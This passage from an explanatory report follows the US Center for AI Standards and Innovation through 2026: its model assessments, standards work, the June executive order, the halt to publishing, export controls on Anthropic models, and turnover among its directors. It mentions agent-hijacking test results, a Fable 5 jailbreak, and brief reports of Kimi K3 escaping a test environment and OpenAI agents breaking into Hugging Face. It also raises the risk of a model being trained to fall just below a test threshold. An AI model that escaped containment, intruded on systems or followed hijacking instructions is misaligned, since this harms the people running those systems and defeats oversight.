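These assessments are open to the objection that the Center is not neutral. People trust NIST's measurements because it has no stake in the result, but here it compared American products with foreign rivals on the orders of an administration that wanted the American ones to win. The Center's stated aims include supporting the adoption of American AI abroad, and Lutnick used the first report to promote it. Disclosure is also uneven. According to NIST's slides, the Center shares evaluation results confidentially with American developers under its memoranda with them, so that they can improve their safeguards, but it can announce a weakness in a Chinese model in a press release.

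The reply is that a measurement should be judged by its method, whoever pays for it. If R1-0528 follows hijackers' instructions 12 times as often as the US models tested, a company choosing a model for its email assistant should know that, even if the result suits the commerce secretary. The later reports include results that an office writing sales material would have left out, such as V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. UK AISI also put its name to the assessment of Kimi K3, and could have declined if it distrusted the tests.

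Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, complained on its blog that the DeepSeek report did not specify which narratives the Center had tested or how it had judged their accuracy. NIST's short announcement does omit these details, but the December assessment refers readers to a section of the full DeepSeek report for the political test's methodology.

The reply is most convincing for the capability scores, which outsiders can partly check and which agree with estimates made elsewhere. It is less convincing for the private hijacking and misuse tests, where the ranking is plausible but the exact ratios depend on attacks that nobody else can see. It fails for the claims that NIST and Lutnick added to the 2025 results, such as the supposed lag in adoption, which the Center's own figures contradict. A buyer who ignored the quotations could use the tables in the five assessments with some confidence.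 But foreign governments, which the Center also has to persuade to accept American standards, are more likely to have read the quotations than the tables.

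## Promoting American standards and opposing foreign regulation

Lutnick directed the Center to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology and to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. These jobs overlap because governments often rely on technical standards when they write or apply their laws.

### How countries agree on a standard

Work on a voluntary standard usually starts when companies find that their products don't work together or that buyers can't compare them. A standards body sets up a working group, mostly of engineers whose employers pay for their time. The group writes a draft, collects objections and revises it until it has enough support to publish.

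International standards bodies approve standards in different ways. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), each country's national standards body casts one vote. A draft passes if two thirds of the countries active on the committee approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast oppose it. ISO writes its AI standards in a joint committee with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private body that Laurie Locascio left NIST to run, casts the American vote. NIST can send experts, offer drafts and try to persuade other delegations, but it does not vote. The countries of the European Union have up to 27 votes between them, compared with one for the United States. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's protocols, doesn't hold formal votes. Its working group chairs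 judge whether the participating engineers have reached "rough consensus".

A country gains when a standard resembles what its companies already do. Suppose an international standard specifies how an AI shopping agent proves to an online shop whose money it may spend, and the method is based on one American company's product. That company would have nothing to change, while a Korean rival would have to rewrite its software. Shops that had installed the standard method would have little reason to support another. If the American company held patents on the method, it could also collect licence fees.

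Standards also influence law. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows the official European standards is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. European bodies write those standards but can adopt international texts. An American delegation could therefore make the Act cheaper to comply with through its work on an international standards committee, without any change to the law. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a legal commentary, advises organizations to watch whether NIST's guidelines influence the rules that implement the Act.

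The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's largest business lobby, wants American AI standards to become the "gold standard worldwide". The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* reverses cause and effect, predicting that whoever builds the largest ecosystem "will set the global standards". Both can be true, but if market share shapes standards more than the reverse, American companies' sales matter more than the Center's committee work.

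### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

The Center's main standards project began on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* argued that AI agents could already work for hours on their own, but their usefulness depended on how well they dealt with outside systems and internal data. Without reliable, interoperable agents, NIST feared "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". It also wanted to cement American dominance "at the technological frontier".

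The first of the Initiative's three pillars is to help industry develop standards for agents and to maintain American leadership in international standards bodies. According to the project's web page, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can build on. Companies are supposed to write the standards themselves.

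The second pillar concerns open protocols, the shared rules by which agents exchange messages with tools and with each other. A travel agent program, for example, needs an agreed way to request prices from an airline's system, even if different companies made the two. NIST looks for obstacles to such protocols, and the National Science Foundation funds work on the development and security of open-source ones. American companies were ahead in this area before the Center got involved. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools, in 2024, and Google published a protocol for communication between agents in 2025.

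The third pillar is research on security and identity. If a user gives an agent her password, a shop cannot distinguish the agent from the user or know that she allowed it to spend only $50. A better system would give the agent its own credential, which would state the agent's identity, the person it acts for and the spending limit. The shop could then refuse a $500 order, and the user could cancel the credential without changing her password. NIST also develops security evaluations under this pillar, partly so that consumers can compare agents.

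The Center was already consulting the public on agent security when the Initiative started. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reported that in January the Center had asked developers, users and security researchers how they protected agents against hijacking and other attacks. The Center still referred to safety in its request, warning that unchecked security risks might "impact public safety" as well as consumer confidence and adoption. The request drew about 400 replies, according to NIST, and the Center also held a workshop on classifying how agents use tools. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which works with the Center on the Initiative, ran a second consultation on agents' identity and authorization until 2 April.

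NIST also planned listening sessions on what kept particular sectors from adopting AI. In its March slides, it announced roundtables on healthcare, finance and education with the White House science office. A hospital may avoid using an agent because nobody can explain the agent's mistakes or because the hospital's records system is too old, and a common protocol would solve neither problem. NIST could use the sessions to test the Initiative's premise that missing standards were holding back adoption.

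By late November 2026, the public output consisted of guidance and background papers. In *Back to the Future*, on NIST's cybersecurity blog, Fisher (2026) argued for giving agents a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) and three colleagues, including Fisher, continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The same month, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test agents (gHale, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, 2026). The Center's next request for comments, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), was instead about how to measure the extra help people get from AI.

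No international body appears to have adopted a standard from the Initiative by then, though this is weak evidence of failure because an ISO standard commonly takes about three years to develop. Without such adoption, the Mondaq article's claim that the launch turned agent risk into "a regulatory compliance obligation" was premature. A bank could choose to require its suppliers to follow NIST's practices, and a court might one day treat those practices as a measure of reasonable care, but nobody had to follow them.

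### What the Center did about foreign regulation

The Center does not appear to have published any statement on the EU AI Act or any other foreign AI law between June 2025 and late 2026.

In March 2026, NIST presented the Center's five focus areas to its outside advisers. One was to "shape the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI", which could include opposing a foreign law or explaining a benchmark to the Japanese government. Neither the European Union nor foreign regulation appears in the 28 slides. The nearest entry is a recommendation from the AI Action Plan to use the American position in standards bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches to AI governance that promote innovation. NIST listed its zero drafts as the response. These are technical drafts, one on testing AI systems and one on documenting datasets and models.

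The Center's recruitment also suggests that it gave foreign rules a low priority. Smith (2026), in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, reported that the Center was expanding to carry out 17 tasks under the plan. It wanted software engineers, AI researchers, and experts in cybersecurity, biology and measurement. The list did not include trade lawyers or diplomats, whom it would also need to contest European legislation. The Center may still have advised American negotiators privately, which would leave no public trace.

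White House officials made the public case against foreign regulation. At the Paris summit, four months before the charter, Vice President Vance cautioned governments against restricting AI in the name of safety, according to testimony published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He had also called the EU AI Act "excessive", according to an opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). In October 2025, Kratsios, of the White House science office, told an audience in Japan that "we reject global governance of AI innovation", the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. He wanted bilateral agreements instead.

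Kratsios had just signed one of the "Technology Prosperity Deals" that the United States concluded with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea in October. Each deal had a clause about the Center. The White House announced in *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) that the Center's partnerships with the Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes would "refocus" on "metrology", the science of measurement, and "standards innovation".

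The Korean deal also came closest to the charter's language on foreign rules. The two governments were to reduce "operational burdens" for technology companies and digital platforms, particularly barriers to new ways of hosting data. In its summary of the deal, however, the White House did not assign the Center a role in this work.

The Japanese deal has more detail on standards. In the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), the two countries agree to promote exports of their AI hardware, models and applications "and related standards". They also want to understand each other's guidelines and harmonize them where they can. The Center and its Japanese counterpart are to develop good practice in measurement and better understand advanced models. The memorandum creates no legal obligations and commits no money, and either side can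 withdraw.

Harmonizing tests is probably the best way for a measurement body to reduce the burden of regulation. If ten countries each require their own security test of an agent and each test costs $200,000, a developer pays $2 million to sell in all of them. If they accept one another's results, the developer pays $200,000, and no country has to weaken its law. The Center could also examine whether a test required by a foreign law detects the problem it is meant to detect. Evidence that it doesn't would give American negotiators a better argument than a complaint about cost, though the Center might sometimes find that the foreign rule is sensible.

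Groups outside the government opposed foreign rules more combatively. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) told Congress in June that the United States should resist foreign regulatory models that would burden American businesses. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued that fines and compliance costs in allied countries take engineers away from building products, and that weakening American companies would leave a gap for China to fill. The Salt Lake Tribune article made the European case, arguing that if Europe held firm, it could steer AI worldwide towards models that protect fundamental rights, and its own companies would gain from competing on equal terms with foreign ones. Compliance does cost money, as ITIF points out, but whether a rule is "unnecessary" depends on what harm it prevents, and the charter gives no test for that.

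### From safety institutes to a measurement network

Cooperation among the institutes began under Biden. In April 2024 the American and British institutes agreed to develop tests together, run at least one joint exercise on a public model and explore exchanging staff, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. Raimondo said the partnership would cover "the full spectrum of risks", to society as well as to national security. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and Britain.

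The 2025 deal with Britain kept much of the practical cooperation. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) lists best practices in measurement, a better understanding of the most advanced models and exchanges of talent between the two institutes, but it no longer describes the purpose as dealing with risks to society. The deal also tied the partnership to trade. *The US UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, by the transatlantic business association BritishAmerican Business, traces it to the trade deal of May 2025, which set a basic 10% tariff on most British goods. Verdict reported that the technology deal would take effect alongside progress on the trade deal, so a dispute over farm products could in principle delay an agreement on testing AI. The Center and UK AISI still worked together closely enough to publish their joint assessment of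 Kimi K3 in July 2026.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, gives its new name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members had met in San Diego the week before, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. Britain became the network's coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) emphasized the removal of the word, while the British announcement attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

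The Center's part in the network's renaming is unclear. The British announcement lists the United States as a member and quotes a British minister and the interim director of UK AISI, but no American. The new name closely fits American policy. In the previous three months, Washington had persuaded three of the network's members to describe their work with the Center in terms of measurement and standards. But Britain had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in February, before the Americans did, so it needed little persuading. Several members, including Japan, Canada and Singapore, kept "safety" in their institutes' names.

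The network wrote technical guidance under its new name. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, reports that members agreed evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, explain their methods so others can repeat the work, state their uncertainty, and check results across languages and cultures. Members had not settled how much to publish about tests of dangerous abilities, or whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the measured ability could lead to real-world harm. The second question might have been easier for a group with "safety" in its name, since a test of safety probably needs such an account, while a test of mathematical skill does not.

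The members met again in Seoul in summer 2026, when they completed their first joint guidance for outside organizations that evaluate models. It covers, among other subjects, capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for instance by trying different instructions and tools. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance builds on existing publications, "most notably NIST AI 800-2", the Center's guide to automated evaluations, which was published as a draft for public comment early that year. Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on one of the open questions in AI measurement, but the British account lists none from the United States.

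The United States was therefore less of a leader in the network than in 2024, but its technical work still shaped what the network produced. Other institutes could read the draft of NIST AI 800-2, compare it with their own practice and take what was useful, so the Center did not need to advocate for it as the American approach.

### Can a measurement body also be an advocate?

The Center could lose that kind of influence if other countries come to see it as a salesman for American models. If it proposed a test for agent hijacking at ISO and the results favored American models, a Brazilian delegate would have no easy way of knowing whether the Center had passed over another good test on which American models did worse. Even an accurate test could be one-sided because of what the Center chose to measure. The delegate would also know that the Center's charter calls for American dominance, and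 that NIST advertised its automated attack system to its advisers by pointing out "how much more vulnerable P.R.C. models are". Brazil's vote counts as much as the American one, so suspicion alone could defeat the proposal.

Publishing the test reduces the problem because the Brazilian institute can then run it on any model and propose changes, and the American delegation cannot pass the text alone. The Center has published its improvements to the AgentDojo hijacking tests. For tests that must stay private, the other countries have to rely on the Center's reputation.

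Defenders of the charter can also answer that every government promotes its interests through standards, so a delegate to a standards body who distrusted the Center merely for serving its government would have to distrust most other delegates too. The British and Japanese deals both promise to shape global telecommunications standards around the partners' "shared priorities", a phrase the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025) quotes from the British text. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* urges governments on both sides of the Atlantic to use their market power to gain influence over standards. China has a national strategy for raising its influence in international standards bodies.

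This is a good argument for American lobbying for American standards, but a weaker one for giving the job to the office that runs the tests. Britain has a national laboratory for measurement, a separate body that votes on standards, and a trade ministry that negotiates. The United States could divide the work in the same way. ANSI already votes on standards, and the US Trade Representative publishes an annual report on foreign trade barriers, which can include technology rules. Britain's separation is imperfect, since UK AISI belongs to the ministry that promotes the country's technology industry, but UK AISI has no published instruction to secure British dominance.

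So far the conflict has done little visible damage, at least among allies, who continued to test models with the Center and cite its guidance. The Center's silence on foreign laws has probably helped. The European Union belongs to the network, so if the Center campaigned against the AI Act, its staff would have to agree on model-testing methods with colleagues of the officials who enforce the act.

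## The June 2026 executive order and the halt to public reports

Before spring 2026, the Center had few rivals inside the government in testing American frontier models. That changed after April, when Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities. In a summary of the order that followed, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned that such models can find unknown vulnerabilities on their own, write working exploits and carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human input.

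Speed matters most here. Suppose a software maker announces a flaw and a hospital takes three weeks to install the fix. An attacker who needs two months to write an exploit is too late, but one whose model writes it in an afternoon has almost three weeks to attack. The same model could have found the flaw for the software maker before any attacker did. Officials therefore had reason to want early access, both to learn how dangerous a model was and to give defenders a head start with it.

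The law firm Lewis Brisbois' commentary *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* attributes the administration's change of direction to these models and calls it a notable departure for a White House that had revoked Biden's AI order on its first day. The change took months of internal debate, according to *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, by the law firm A&O Shearman. Trump planned to sign the order in May but called off the ceremony on the day it was due to take place, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that several technology executives had objected to the draft, and that the version he signed on 2 June was narrower.

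### The order of 2 June

Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of testing. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, while CISA helps civilian agencies and utilities defend their networks. The three agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks.

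The first was a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold above which the order calls a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers, but the order does not provide for publishing them.

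The second task was to create a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to count as covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. For example, a company that plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 October could let government testers use it from 1 September. The banks would then use it to look for flaws in their own systems before its public release. The order states that nothing in this section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

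The order does not name the Center. Its only mention of NIST requires the three agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, on the benchmarks and the framework. Commerce is not among those the NSA's director consults when deciding whether a model is covered. NIST could therefore pass on the Center's advice about how to measure a model, but it is not guaranteed a role in interpreting the results.

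The three agencies must also coordinate with others "as appropriate", which would let them use the Center's testers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, thought assessments under the order might build on the Center's existing evaluations. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer now at the security company HackerOne, told Axios that the Center's absence was "hard to ignore" and that people would ask whether its role was shrinking or only changing. The Commerce Department declined to answer questions about it.

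The order does not remove any of the Center's existing tasks. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but gave expert help with pathogens could fall below the threshold. Lutnick's charter still assigned biosecurity and chemical weapons to the Center, and the order set up no other body to test for them. But the Center lost some of its standing that week, when Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum, which had made the office the government's main contact for AI developers. The new memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not the Center, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. After that, the Center's claim to be the industry's main contact rested on Lutnick's statement.

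### The instruction to stop publishing

The same article, from the week after the signing, reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, had told the Center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston responded by praising Cairncross and calling the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort", but her quoted remarks neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. In July, Transformer also wrote that the administration had stopped the reports.

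The Journal's sources described a contest over who should evaluate models. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to give security more weight, and some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control. Others were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order had directed a new group to do what the Center was already doing. David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House on AI, worried that overzealous testing, whoever ran it, would slow the release of models.

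OpenAI sided with the Center. It had talked with officials about the importance of preserving the Center's power, and it called for giving the Center more resources and responsibilities in a policy paper published the week of the order. OpenAI had worked with the Center's testers for almost two years and may have thought they did good work. It may also have preferred a civilian office that cannot block a release to national security officials who might block one.

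The Center kept evaluating models internally and working with other agencies, so the instruction, as reported, covered publication but not testing. The halt to publication was incomplete. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, after the Journal's article, and the Center published an assessment of it on 17 July. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed six days later. According to CAISI, Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights by 27 July, so defenders had the report a few days before that deadline.

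About eleven weeks passed between the report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, and the one on GLM-5.2. The two previous gaps were about ten and twenty weeks, so the halt is not apparent from the publication dates alone.

Officials may have lifted the instruction after a month, approved these two reports individually, or never meant it to cover Chinese models. The last explanation fits best with how the new testing process turned out. Its framework excludes open models, and Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy, says in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Reports on those models would not compete with the new reviewers' work. But every assessment the Center is known to have published since its renaming was of a Chinese developer's models, so an instruction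 that covered only American models would mainly have prevented reports the Center might have published later.

Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, believed the halt was real. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August, Khanna (2026) complained that results "are no longer being published", but he also cited the July assessment of Kimi K3. He added that K3 had since escaped a testing environment. The complaint is less contradictory in context, because it follows a passage about the ability of Chinese models to manipulate their answers. The reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both lack the political test that the Center ran in 2025. The halt cannot explain the test's absence from the V4 Pro report, which came out a month before the order.

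The Center appears to have published no further assessments by late November. That is a long time, but the Center had also gone almost five months without publishing one the previous winter, so the gap does not prove that the instruction was still in force.

### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Ten days after the order was signed, the government used its export control powers over the same kind of model. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had reportedly told Bessent about a jailbreak in Fable 5, the public counterpart of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models voluntarily. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify it. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that administers export controls,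 gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a later lawsuit, says that the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

Export controls restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. MeriTalk reported that the directive covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. It therefore barred access for some of Anthropic's own employees. The company said it could not identify and block all these people in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

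The government also improvised the process for lifting the controls. According to Lau and colleagues, White House officials first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the jailbreak. Lutnick wrote that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company did not keep its commitments.

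The Center had a small part in this, although it belongs to the same department. It seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and Chris Fall, who led the Center at the time, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer cites a Politico list of the seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. The list includes Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and the under secretary who oversees export controls, but nobody from the Center. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who pressed Commerce to help reopen access.

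This was a poor use of the Center's staff, because much of the dispute was about how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was, and they had experience with that kind of question. A narrow jailbreak gets a model to answer a few kinds of forbidden request, while a universal one works on nearly all of them. A company can often patch a narrow jailbreak without rebuilding its safeguards. The Center's testers had helped Anthropic look for both kinds in 2025. They may have given officials a private assessment of the Fable 5 jailbreak, but no Center report on it is public, so customers who lost access could not tell whether Amodei or the White House had the better argument.

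The controls also made the new testing scheme look less voluntary. Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organizations vetted by the White House, which it had not planned to do. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. A developer that declined a 30-day review would remember what happened to Anthropic after it refused a request. However, the government lifted the controls after 18 days, and no developer is publicly known to have suffered for staying out of the framework. The order forbids reading its testing section as a licensing power, but it could not remove the export-control powers that Commerce already had.

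### The unpublished framework

The White House said it finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but it did not publish the text. An unnamed official told reporters that just because something was unclassified "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Companies invited to the White House on 4 August could review the framework. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), they agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

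Most of what is known comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework applies to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review, with no single office in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release, so that reviewers would be less likely to test an outdated version.

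The Center could be among those reviewers. Transformer reported in July that the Center was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was preparing. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether it got that role or whether its own agreements with developers continue alongside the new scheme.

### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit

In June, a bipartisan group of four House members wrote to Lutnick about the legal basis for the export controls. On 3 August, five Senate Democrats, including Mark Warner and Kirsten Gillibrand, asked senior officials to explain within 30 days how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models. They wanted an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. They mainly argued that companies at home and abroad may hedge by adopting Chinese models if a "black-box" process can cut off an American one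 without warning. MeriTalk reported that they also thought a rigorous process for evaluating frontier models would ultimately need a statute.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian tendencies in American government, asked four agencies for records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal documents. In *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the group asked for the framework's complete text, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority for it. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July under the June order.

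Cairncross's office answered on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The export-control bureau and the Treasury did not reply within the ten days the law allows for deciding on urgent requests. The White House science office asked Protect Democracy to send its request another way. On 1 September the group sued all four agencies and asked the court to order them to produce the records by the end of the month.

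Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that the case was urgent because each new model passing through the review was subject to rules that nobody could examine in time. It also cited Congress's pending decision on whether to extend a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. A senior official had said GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without that law.

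The group did not ask for classified material. It argued that the order classifies only the benchmarking process and that the government had already shown the framework to selected companies. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but it did not produce the main documents. Cairncross's office later sent a letter declining to release key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

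Neither NIST nor the Center is a defendant, and the requests do not cover the Center's model assessments, so even a complete victory for Protect Democracy would not change the June instruction on publication. But it might reveal whether the Center has any part in the reviews.

### Secrecy or publication

Officials have offered little public argument for secrecy, but a serious one is that a detailed report on a model's weaknesses can guide attackers. If testers find a phrase that makes a model write working exploits, publishing the phrase before the developer blocks it would let criminals use it. The threshold for a covered model is also better kept secret. A developer who knew the test questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services could learn something about which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous.

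The argument is weaker for the Center's assessments, which mostly contain scores. A criminal choosing between free tools could learn from the Kimi K3 report that this model is better at attacking networks than GLM-5.2, but could also find that out by downloading and trying both. The manager of a small company's network probably won't run that test. The report's finding that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had initial access gives her a reason to spend money on defences now.

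The security argument for secrecy is weaker still for the framework. Knowing how many days the government has to review a model, or which law authorizes the review, does not help anyone break into a computer. The names of trusted partners, which Protect Democracy requested, are a harder case, because a list of organizations that hold an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities would show thieves where they could steal it. The government could withhold those names for a few months and still publish how it chose the partners. Companies also have a fair claim to keep their trade secrets, which the June order protects with nondisclosure rules.

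The argument for publication is that it lets outsiders check the Center's assessments. Readers could question its claims about DeepSeek's adoption and V4 Pro's lag only because it had published the figures behind them. Assessments of closed American models need this scrutiny more than assessments of Chinese ones, because outsiders cannot download the closed models and repeat the tests. An error in an unpublished assessment of a closed model might delay a harmless product or allow the release of a dangerous one, and only the officials and the developer could notice it.

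Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. On its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy accuses the administration of having retaliated against AI companies before. It offers no evidence that officials have applied the framework unfairly, but a company that suspected unfair treatment would struggle to prove it without knowing the rules. Lau and colleagues report that Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, who was about to join OpenAI, complained that the rules for approval kept shifting and were "always a secret, even to the administration itself".

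Publishing after a delay is a working compromise. Government testers found flaws in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic described publicly after dealing with them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI and outside investigators published long accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy cites this precedent against the government. Delay works less well for open-weight models, because a developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. But keeping the findings secret does not repair those copies either, and defenders need to know what the copies can do.

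## Directors, White House control and a second renaming in 2026

The dispute over who should evaluate frontier models also disrupted the Center's leadership. Between April and July 2026, the Commerce Department picked a director, dropped him within days, and lost his successor after three months, leaving the Center with an acting head. In October, the White House planned to supervise some of the Center's senior officials directly. By then the Center had been renamed for the second time in sixteen months.

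### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April, the month Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, the department chose Collin Burns as director. Burns was a former OpenAI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic. Accounts differ on whether he ever took up the post. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, published by the conservative Daily Signal on 23 April, Mitchell (2026) reported that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the government hired Burns as director and fired him within days.

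Accounts also differ on why Burns was removed. The Washington Post reported, according to MeriTalk's summary, that the White House removed him after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. The only reason a Commerce official gave the Daily Signal was that the department had decided to move in a different direction. That is vague enough to fit the Post's explanation, which is plausible given the government's quarrel with Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". The National Security Agency was nevertheless using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Axios reporting that Mitchell cites.

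If the Post is right, the White House probably had little part in choosing Burns, because anyone who looked at his career would have seen that he had worked at Anthropic. The White House could still reverse the department's choice within days, weeks before the June order and months before any plan to have the Center's officials report to it.

Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned it at the companies that build them, so a rule against hiring from those companies would leave the Center with few candidates. There are reasonable objections to appointing someone from a leading developer. He might favour his old employer or own shares in it, and its competitors might hesitate to give him their unreleased models. But the government could have required Burns to sell any shares and stay out of decisions about Anthropic.

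Fall, by contrast, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, which funds much of the country's physics research, in Trump's first term. In April, a Commerce spokesman called him the "next Director" of the Center and praised his scientific leadership, without describing the appointment as temporary. On 20 July, the department confirmed to Axios that Fall was resigning, and an official said the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary. That may be true, since the department and Fall could have agreed privately that he would stay only a few months. But the department mentioned this only when he was leaving, and by then it made his departure look less like a setback.

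The removed announcement, the June order and the reported halt to publication all came during Fall's three months in the job, but there is no public evidence that he left because of any of them.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the Center's acting director. A former dean of engineering at Purdue University, he had taken office at NIST only on 30 June. Commerce expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks", Axios reported, and Raman was already reviewing candidates. Almost sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the Center still had no permanent leader. Procedure does not easily explain the delay, because the post does not need Senate approval and the department had replaced Burns within days.

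Raman also runs the rest of NIST, which has thousands of employees, so the Center's senior officials have presumably handled much of its daily management. The White House wanted three people from this group.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the Center to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Information did not name the three. Reuters also said the Center had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, which is some evidence that the new scheme had not excluded it.

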